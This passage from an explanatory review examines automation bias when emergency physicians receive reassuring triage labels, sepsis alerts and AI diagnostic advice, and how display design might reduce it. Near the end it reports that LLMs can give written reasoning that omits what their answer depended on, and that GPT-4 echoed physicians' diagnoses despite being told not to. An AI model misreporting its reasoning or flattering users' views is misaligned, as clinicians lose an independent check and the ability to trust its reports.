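| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| PE diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
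| PE diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Physicians ordered BNP, a blood test that helps to diagnose worsening heart failure, more often when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure. So they were still investigating, but they focused more on heart failure and less on the disease that the nurse had not mentioned.

The last row gives reason to suspect delay because it includes clots found in the emergency department as well as those found later. The 30-day rates were about the same whether or not the nurse mentioned heart failure, so the mention apparently did little to indicate who had a clot, and other physicians must have later found clots that the emergency physicians did not. The counts are small, but the difference is striking. When the note mentioned heart failure, emergency physicians diagnosed two of the 43 clots found within 30 days. When it did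 not, they diagnosed 231 of 1,081. At that second rate, they would have diagnosed about nine of the 43.

This reasoning assumes that a clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit. Some may have formed afterwards, perhaps while the patient lay in a hospital bed. Patients whose note mentioned heart failure tended to have more severe heart failure, so they may have had more of these later clots. If so, the figures exaggerate the delay.

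### What the comparison controls for

Some physicians order many more PE tests than others, which could create a false association between triage notes that mention heart failure and less PE testing. Suppose Dr. A tests 20% of breathless patients and Dr. B tests 5%, and neither reads the triage note. Each sees 100 patients, but nurses mention heart failure for only 10 of Dr. A's patients and for 50 of Dr. B's. The two doctors would then test 7.5% of the patients whose notes mention heart failure and 14.6% of the others.

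Ly and colleagues addressed this with physician fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each physician's patients only with that physician's other patients. This would remove the difference in the example. They also adjusted for the year, the month and whether the visit fell on a weekend.

Fixed effects do not adjust for differences between the patients themselves, and there were many. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for the emergency medicine digest JournalFeed, points out that patients without the label had more of the features that suggest PE. A fast pulse was recorded in 21.2% of them, compared with 13.7% of those with the label. They were also more likely to have had a recent cancer or an earlier clot, and less likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the past year, so physicians had good reason to test them more.

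Adjusting for these differences narrowed the gap in testing only from 5.2 points to 4.6, and a smaller analysis of closely matched patients gave similar results. The 30-day figures also suggest that a lower risk of PE doesn't fully explain the gap. Their confidence interval extends to a risk about a fifth lower for labelled patients, but physicians tested them about a third less often. However, the records lacked some of what physicians see, including swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure, and coughing blood, which suggests a clot. Walsh-Blackmore adds that some of the tests counted as PE tests, such as a chest CT with contrast, have other uses.

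Ly and colleagues allow for two further explanations. The nurse may have known the patient from earlier episodes of heart failure, or the patient may have told both the nurse and the physician that "it's my heart failure again". In the second case, the physician could have anchored on the patient's words without reading the nurse's. Early information would still have had too much influence, but removing the nurse's words from the screen would not help.

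It is also unclear whether testing less was a mistake for most of these patients. Only 1.1% of them had a PE, which is below the testing threshold of 1.8% or 2%, though some who went untested because of the label presumably had an individual risk above it. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they expect that anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. Emergency physicians also failed to diagnose 79% of the clots in patients without the label, which supports that expectation.

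### Whether a machine's output would do the same

A triage program or an LLM that suggested "heart failure" would, like the nurse's label, give the physician a diagnosis to consider before meeting the patient. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist, so there is no strong reason to expect a machine's label to have less influence than a nurse's. Software also often comes with impressive figures from its developer, whereas the nurse's label came with no claim to accuracy. A program that reads the triage note may also just repeat the nurse's guess.

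Physicians may respond differently to an AI prediction than to a nurse's words. The nurse has seen and spoken to the patient, so a physician who gives weight to her words may be trusting an observation that never reached the record. Physicians would not extend the same trust to a program that had only the record. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, and emergency physicians might do the same. The content may also differ, since "CHF" (congestive heart failure) offers an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, while a computed "PE risk 1%" only makes pulmonary embolism unlikely.

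The finding probably applies fairly well to AI tools that display a named diagnosis at triage, but poorly to those that show a probability after the examination. It can't be evidence of automation bias itself, because no automated tool was involved.

Hospitals that already use risk scores could check their own records to see whether the software's labels affect how often physicians order tests. Where software labels everyone below 2% "low risk", patients at 1.9% and 2.1% are practically alike, but only the first gets the label. If testing drops abruptly below the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. This comparison would avoid most of the doubts about why a nurse writes "CHF" for one patient and not another. Whether the drop was a mistake would still depend on how many of the untested patients turned out to be ill.

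### How well physicians choose whom to test on their own

A missed diagnosis after a reassuring output counts against the software only if the physician would have done better without it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, give reason to doubt that physicians always would. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015, in which physicians saw no computed risk. The researchers later trained a model on 16,405 variables known at the start of each visit to predict which patients would benefit from a stress test or cardiac catheterization, used to test for a blocked coronary artery. They counted a test as beneficial if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery.

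Physicians tested many patients who had little to gain. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk later had a stent or surgery, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. An estimated 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

The low-risk result is directly relevant to reassuring outputs because physicians tested these patients even though the model would have classified them as low risk. They perhaps often did so because of something missing from the model's data, such as how the patient looked. If those impressions had been a reliable guide to disease, far more than 1% of the tests should have found blocked arteries. Still, a physician who had cancelled all of these tests based on the model's prediction would have missed a few blocked arteries.

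Physicians also tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest of five risk groups. This doesn't prove that they were wrong, because they had information that the model lacked. When the researchers gave a second model the ECG tracings, its risk estimates fell for all the highest-risk untested patients who had a tracing. The physicians had evidently seen something reassuring on the ECG, and the first model had overestimated the risk.

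Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Among the tiny fraction with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%. Some physicians may have recognised the danger but judged the patient too frail for treatment. However, even a frail patient with a suspected heart attack would normally get an ECG. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, the rate was still 4.3%.

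A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. Some triage shifts led to more testing than others, and patients arrived on one shift or another largely by chance. More testing made no measurable difference to patients on average. But high-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those on the shifts that tested least.

The physicians' choices resembled a simple model with 49 variables more than the 224-variable model that best predicted test results. They misjudged risk partly because they gave too much weight to conspicuous symptoms, above all chest pain. Ly had earlier found in the Veterans Affairs data that physicians order more PE tests after recently seeing a patient with a PE. These findings show that some patients with heart attacks go home untested even when physicians aren't using diagnostic software. They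 don't show that physicians would choose better if they saw the model's estimate, because none of the physicians saw it.

### Patients for whom no sepsis alert appears

With alert software, the absence of an alert is the reassuring output. The most widely studied alert software in US hospitals is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a common electronic record system. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined the model's first version in two county emergency departments in Houston. Of 145,885 visits in 2023, 5,433 involved sepsis, and no alert appeared in 3,180 of those (59%).

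The software's negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 97.7%. This figure was high mostly because sepsis was rare. The absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only from 3.7% to 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. An alert that the researchers generated at random had a negative predictive value of 98%. A missing alert is therefore very weak evidence for a physician deciding whether to worry about a confused patient with low blood pressure.

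Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. It was clearly better than the original, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. The researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so the other 40% would have had no alert before they met the criteria for sepsis. At that setting, the likelihood ratio of no alert works out at between 0.42 and 0.48, so the absence of an alert is some evidence against sepsis but would leave a strong clinical suspicion largely intact.

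Early in a visit, a missing alert may mean nothing because the software does not yet have a usable score. The developer recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back. Depending on the site, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers had to exclude them.

These figures measure how often the software fails to flag a sick patient, but they do not show whether physicians then missed the diagnosis too. Ostermayer and colleagues argue that physicians often treat sepsis without any prompt. This is probably true, but their data could hardly have shown otherwise, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. If a physician had been reassured by the missing alert and ordered neither, the patient would have been counted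 as not having sepsis.

In an older and more relevant study, *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection*, emergency patients with severe sepsis waited a median of 259 minutes for antibiotics if an alert appeared and 417 minutes if it did not. Antibiotic treatment was adequate for 70% of patients when physicians had both an alert and a prepared set of orders, and for 35% when there was no alert. The difference of more than two and a half hours could mean that physicians waited for the software, that alerts sped up care and their absence changed nothing, or that patients without alerts had less obvious symptoms, which a physician working alone would also have been slow to recognise. Separating these explanations would require knowing how long similar patients waited before the hospital installed the software.

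Other findings are more favourable to alerts. *Defining the impact of delayed antibiotic administration* followed 2,255 patients with suspected infection. Of the 1,388 who triggered no alert, about eight (0.6%) died, compared with 5.3% of those who triggered one. A meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found that electronic alerts were associated with 22% lower mortality. If missing alerts do mislead physicians, the harm is apparently not large enough to cancel the benefit of alerts, at least in the hospitals studied.

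Children's hospitals have the same problem with rare disease. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which about a quarter of cases of shock with low blood pressure occurred without an alert. In another study, adding a clinician's assessment to electronic screening raised the share of true cases among flagged children from 2.94% to 42.0%, but the share of all cases detected rose only from 86.7% to 90.0%. The clinicians helped much more with dismissing false alarms than with finding cases the screening had missed. That might reflect deference to the software, or those children may just have been hard to diagnose.

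### Patients whom AI triage rates as less urgent

A triage tool that wrongly rates a patient as less urgent gives the physician false reassurance before they see the patient. According to a blog post by iatroX, a study in NEJM AI covered 174,648 emergency visits at three sites. After the departments introduced an AI triage tool, triage identified 83.1% of critical-care patients, up from 78.8%. The tool seems to have helped, but about one in six of these patients still got too low a rating. The figures do not show whether physicians took longer to recognise how ill those patients were.

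*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a randomised comparison of three triage systems in 18,000 patients. Complications occurred in 4.42% of patients with AI-supported triage and 10.25% with the Manchester Triage System, a conventional method. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI-supported triage. If these results are right, widespread harm from false reassurance is unlikely. But the differences are surprisingly large for a change in how staff sort patients, and the paper has a single author. Another hospital would need to reproduce the results before anyone relied on them.

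*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found that AI tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of patients as less urgent than they were. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to a tool, but the studies were often small. In one, the tool underrated the urgency of 14 of 126 patients. None of the 14 had life-threatening symptoms, but in such a small group that could easily be due to chance.

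None of this work compares sick patients whom a tool rated low with equally sick patients whose physicians saw no rating. Without that comparison, researchers can count the tool's errors but not the errors physicians made because of them. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* states more broadly that the effect of these systems in real departments remains poorly described.

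### Incident reports and published cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Between 2015 and October 2021, it received at least 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Most concerned mechanical or imaging faults, and 184 involved a single mammography machine. Only 7% of the reports concerned problems with how people used a device, but more than half of those described harm, compared with 13% of the reports about faults in the device.

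Some of the reports do describe false reassurance, mainly in patients. Five people used a home ECG device while having a heart attack, and it showed a normal rhythm. One of them, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, since the device checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack. An emergency physician should know about this limitation.

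Two reports came closer to involving a clinician's decision. In one, software analysed a CT scan and calculated that blood flow in the patient's coronary arteries was adequate. A second analysis gave much worse values, and the patient needed an emergency procedure, but it is unclear from the report whether the first result affected anyone's judgement. In the other, an ultrasound scan failed to show a leaking heart valve because the user had changed the settings. Treatment came late and the patient died. The false reassurance came more from a poor image than from a software calculation.

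There appears to be no well-documented case of an emergency physician who missed a disease because an AI tool's reassuring output led them to stop testing. In Shermer's published case, the physician overrode the label, and the evaluators of SHAKED detected no adverse events. The case series of blocked arteries beneath a "normal" ECG reading show that the computer can be wrong, but it is harder to prove that a physician believed it. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 essay on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything", but the novice is an invented example, like the junior doctor described by Holm and colleagues.

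*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* examined 30 cases from emergency care and identified 25 different biases, but automation bias was not among them. The physicians may have had no software to defer to, or the reviewers may not have looked for automation bias. Anchoring was the most common bias, appearing in 16 cases. Triage cueing, in which the triage assessment steers later thinking, appeared in eight. The reviewers typically found five or six biases in a single case, which suggests that it would be hard to name one as the cause.

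### Why these misses are hard to record

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the error is rare, because hardly any system would record it. When a physician decides against a test, the record contains no abnormal result from it. The patient may recover, die at home or go to another hospital, and the first department may never learn the outcome. Even if it does, the chart seldom shows whether the physician read the risk score, let alone whether the score changed their mind.

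The FDA's system can also miss diagnostic errors that involve no malfunction. If a program gives 100 patients a 1% risk of a disease and one of them has it, the program has worked as intended and there is no malfunction to report. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they are unlikely to know why a physician sent a patient home. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 AI devices, 5.2% of those it examined, but the others may also have caused problems.

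Existing reports often lack the detail needed to interpret them. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Cohen and his co-authors assessed the reporting system for about 950 devices and consider it inadequate for judging safety. They also warn against assuming that a device with many reports is dangerous, since the number may reflect users' mistakes.

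Better reports would still not show what the physician would have done otherwise. For example, when the triage note mentioned heart failure, emergency physicians missed 41 of the 43 clots. At the rate for other patients, they would have missed about 34. So even if the mention of heart failure caused the whole difference, it accounts for about seven of the 41 missed clots, and a reviewer who read all 41 charts could not reliably tell which seven.

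## Tests of ways to reduce automation bias

If a reviewer can't tell which missed diagnoses a misleading label caused, a hospital can't correct automation bias by reviewing mistakes one at a time. It has to change the AI's advice, or how physicians receive it, before the mistakes happen. AI explanations, a popular proposal, did little to protect clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up right answers more often when CORA's citations seemed to support a wrong one. Researchers have also tested warnings, a different order of work and a different form of output. None of these studies measured whether emergency physicians ordered fewer tests after false reassurance, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

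### Warnings attached to each answer

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. The same Pakistani group had earlier found that planted errors misled physicians despite 20 hours of training. In the nudge trial, 72 physicians who had been trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

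The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they then saw a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers averaged the ratings from three LLMs from different model families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the research group's earlier trial, so the nudge may have offset about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and no physicians in the second trial received only correct advice.

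The 7.6-point improvement covers all six cases, so physicians may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations, accepted more of the right ones, or both. It also combines the effects of the benchmark score and the traffic light. The benchmark score is the same for every patient, so it can't help a physician decide which answer to doubt, and a high score could make a wrong answer more convincing. The traffic light therefore seems more likely to have produced the benefit, but only a trial that tested the two separately could confirm this.

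When an AI tool labels a patient "low risk", physicians would learn more from the share of patients with that label who turned out to have the disease, ideally at their own hospital, than from the model's score on benchmark questions. They could compare that share directly with the testing threshold. If 3% of patients labelled low risk for pulmonary embolism have a clot, the label alone doesn't justify skipping the test.

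Physicians can read a traffic-light display in a moment. False warnings would be a bigger problem than the reading time, since a red light shown when the AI tool has correctly found nothing wrong could lead a physician to order a scan for a healthy patient.

### Errors that all the models share

Errors were probably easier for the traffic light to detect in this trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Real errors often arise because a case is hard or a finding is missing, and either can mislead every model at once. If nobody has recorded that a breathless woman fainted, three more models given the same record may also rate her risk as low, which would turn the light green.

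Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong (all figures in this example are invented). The rating models give a green light to 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so 820 answers get a green light and 10 of those (1.2%) are wrong. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from findings missing from the record, so all 40 get a green light. The rating models still catch 90% of the other 60 errors, so 856 answers get a green light and 46 of those (5.4%) are wrong. Answers with a green light are still safer than average, but their risk of error is more than four times what a physician would expect if the models made their mistakes independently.

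In *AI Consilium*, a study of LLMs that act as panels of medical specialists, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement within a panel can't serve as a measure of quality. They also cite research in which pressure to reach consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Averaging the models' ratings could have a similar effect. If two models rate an answer at 95% and 90%, and a third detects a danger and rates it at 25%, the average is still fairly high, at 70%. Showing the lowest rating would keep the objection visible but would also produce more false warnings.

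A more demanding trial would use errors that the model had made by itself, including some caused by missing findings.

### Whose opinion comes first

An AI's suggestion should anchor physicians less if they have already settled on an answer. Interface designers call steps that make people think before relying on advice "cognitive forcing." Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion to appear, or ask to see it. These steps reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this acceptance most.

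Forcing people to think first can also make them reject good advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, summarise studies in which people who had to wait for advice, or make a provisional decision first, became less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. They also describe an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they were shown the advice first.

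Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six vignettes, which Goh and colleagues had also used in their GPT-4 trial. A customised version of GPT-4 listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and critiqued each one. Of the participants, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system and could then revise them.

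| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between answering first and seeing the AI's analysis first could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the analysis first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who answered first. The difference in time was significant only when Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

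Committing to an answer first therefore gave no advantage in this trial and may have been a handicap. But the trial doesn't show whether it protects physicians from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI usually did better than the physicians. If answering first makes people resist all advice, they will do worse when most of the advice is good, as it was in this trial, but better when most of it is bad, which the trial didn't test.

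The best evidence of harm comes from the physicians who answered first, because the trial recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. All but one of those 12 scores fell by a single point out of four. The AI clearly still influenced these physicians after they had written down an answer, although some may have changed their minds simply because they took a second look. Physicians in the other group gave no answers before seeing the AI's analysis, so it is unclear whether the AI harmed their scores more.

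An emergency physician could commit to an estimate much faster than Everett's participants wrote out their analyses. Physicians in Kline and colleagues' 2009 trial recorded a single probability, which takes seconds and leaves a record of any disagreement with the printout. The trial did not test whether recording the estimate changed how physicians used the printout.

### Information with and without a recommendation

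A tool could also organise the facts and leave the decision to the physician. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this idea with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and critical care clinicians, who listened to 12 short cases based on severely injured children. They had until 30 seconds after each recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or certain other urgent treatments.

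Participants had no AI support for three cases. For another three, a display collected the findings as a voice read them out, and it highlighted the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the display also showed computed risks and recommendations about transfusion and neurosurgery at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not significantly improve decisions (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the recommendations made the difference. The timing of the answers is another reason to doubt that they did. The table shows how often participants' final answers were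 correct, according to when they chose them.

| | Chosen during the recording | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical during the recording, yet answers chosen at that stage were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Some participants corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, which removed that answer from the first column and raised the 64% a little. The rest of the gap may be chance, so the recommendations could help less than they appear to.

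Most participants did not change their answers to match the recommendations. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, they switched to the right answer in only 15 of 66 decisions (23%). When a wrong recommendation followed a right answer, they switched to the wrong one in two of 31 (6%). Physicians in the dermatology study switched much more often in both situations (64% and 35%). The tasks were very different, but the pattern is consistent with late advice doing less harm and also less good. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, participants had moved on before it appeared.

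Neither display measurably slowed the participants down. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful because it "forces me to stop and think". Others worried about the legal consequences of going against the AI.

The experiment concerned urgent treatment, so it provides little evidence about discharge. Its results also combine recommendations for treatment with recommendations against it, which are the closest thing to reassurance. Summaries of the facts can also mislead. One surgical resident warned that a display could "de-emphasize information that is not given".

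### What a reassuring answer could state

The resident's concern applies directly to the woman who fainted on the stairs. Her 1% estimate would be much less misleading if the screen also stated which findings the program had received, which important ones it lacked, which dangerous diagnoses remained open, and what new finding would change the estimate. For example:

> The patient's risk of pulmonary embolism is 1%, based on her age, pulse and oxygen level. No one recorded whether she fainted. The risk is 2.9% if she did and 0.8% if she did not. Heart attack and aortic tear were not assessed.

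This proposed wording uses numbers from the earlier invented example. It would prompt the physician to ask about fainting and show that the answer matters, because 2.9% is above the 2% testing threshold.

The program should not list every blank field, or physicians will soon stop reading the list. It could show only the missing findings that would take the patient over the threshold by themselves. A finding can do this if:

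likelihood ratio > threshold odds ÷ current odds

To take a patient over a 2% threshold, a finding needs a likelihood ratio above about 2 if the patient starts at 1%, and above about 6.8 if the patient starts at 0.3%, so the list would be shorter for the lower-risk patient. Two weaker findings together could still take a patient over the threshold, and the ratios would need to allow for any overlap with information the program already has.

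Asking about fainting takes a few seconds per patient, but in the earlier example, testing everyone who had fainted would require 34 D-dimer tests for each patient with a clot, plus a CT scan for everyone with a positive result.

Stating which diagnoses have not been ruled out would discourage physicians from treating a low risk of pulmonary embolism as a general all-clear. But if every answer lists the same five diseases, physicians may ignore the list or order tests for all five.

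Physicians seem to want some of this information. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 emergency physicians and surgeons, and 15 wanted a decision tool to show the patient information that its model had used. Only three wanted details of the model's performance, so warnings about reliability may be less welcome. These preferences do not show that either kind of information would improve decisions.

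Trials have tested some related features, but only in combination with others. Everett's system showed where its assessment differed from the physician's and listed evidence against each diagnosis. Kline's 2014 program advised no further testing only if clinical suspicion was low. None of the trials in this section tested a list of missing findings or open diagnoses. Researchers have also studied counterfactual explanations, which show how a model's output would change if an input changed. Mastrianni and colleagues describe the evidence on explanations in general as mixed, with some studies finding less overreliance on wrong outputs and others finding more.

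LLMs pose a further problem, because their account of how they reached an answer may be inaccurate. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that an LLM's written reasoning can justify an answer without mentioning information the answer depended on. They also cite a study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained significant errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies mainly assessed whether LLM diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced physicians.

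The hospital's own software should therefore list the inputs from the data it sent to the LLM, instead of asking the LLM what it used. This list would show what the LLM received, but not how much weight it gave each finding. The software could also check for missing information by comparing the record with a fixed checklist for each complaint, but it would miss the omission of an unusual sign that is not on the checklist.

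### Second opinions that repeat the first

A second opinion is most useful when it doesn't depend on the first. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first had to paste their diagnoses into the system along with the case. The researchers told the model to disregard these diagnoses when forming its own opinion, but it did not always do so. In a later analysis of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

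The sample was small, and Everett and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the difference in diagnoses is very large. They suggest the difference may reflect how developers train LLMs. Training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Committing to a diagnosis first may therefore protect the physician from anchoring on the AI's answer but bias that answer toward the physician's diagnosis. A simple solution would be to send the AI the findings without the physician's diagnosis, and reveal the two opinions only after both are complete.

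Leaving out the diagnosis would not remove judgements already in the record. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine that used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source LLMs which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. When given neutral clinical information, all three models identified the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

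Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the researchers then added 18 other kinds of detail to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed the model's choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates for any model and hospital, but the frequent-visitor label caused harmful changes in every combination of model and hospital tested. Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm.

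Stigmatising descriptions did more damage than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the facts rather than the tone. For example, the stigmatising counterpart of "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a different medical situation. Still, injecting heroin that day is hardly a reason to consider someone at lower risk of deteriorating, so the drop in priority is hard to defend.

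The study did not involve physicians, and the models chose between two patients instead of ranking a full waiting room. But it shows how a second opinion can falsely reassure a physician. If a nurse writes "frequent visitor" and the physician takes the patient less seriously, an LLM that reads the same note may also rate the patient as less urgent. The LLM would then seem to confirm the physician's judgement, although the same phrase had influenced both. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews LLMs' decisions, and points out that it is known to skew clinicians' decisions too.

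Consulting several models might not solve the problem, because the frequent-visitor label affected all three LLMs in Jarrett's study. Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes record symptoms, which could help both the physician and the software. But a history of drug use or repeated visits is sometimes medically important, so it can't always be left out. Jarrett's team recommends that before hospitals use a triage model in care, they check it against the outcomes of past patients and test whether these details change its recommendations.

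Human triage is also a flawed standard. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff gave about a third of the most urgent patients the wrong triage level. A model that repeats some human biases could still make fewer mistakes overall, but it would be poor at catching the mistakes that those biases cause.

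### The cost of distrust

The easiest way to stop physicians from accepting wrong advice is to make them distrust all advice, but they may then reject good advice too. In the dermatology study, physicians corrected 110 answers after good advice from CORA and abandoned 17 right answers after bad advice. A warning that halved both numbers would have prevented eight or nine errors, but also 55 corrections.

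A warning that reduces trust in right and wrong advice by the same proportion would be worthwhile only if accepting one piece of bad advice did more than about 6.5 times as much harm as rejecting one piece of good advice. But in that case CORA's advice would do more harm than good overall, and the hospital should switch it off instead of adding a warning. Such a warning is therefore never the best option, because it reduces the benefit of any tool that does more good than harm.

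A remedy has to make physicians reject a larger share of wrong advice than of right advice. Qazi's traffic light is designed to do this, unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes." In the pediatric trauma experiment, participants who had first chosen the right answer nearly always kept it after seeing a wrong recommendation, but those who had first chosen a wrong answer usually kept it even after seeing a correct recommendation.

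The downside of doubting a reassuring output also depends on what the physician does next. Asking a breathless woman whether she has fainted takes a few seconds, but a CT scan can harm her. A warning that leads to a question can therefore be wrong far more often than one that leads straight to a scan and still be useful.
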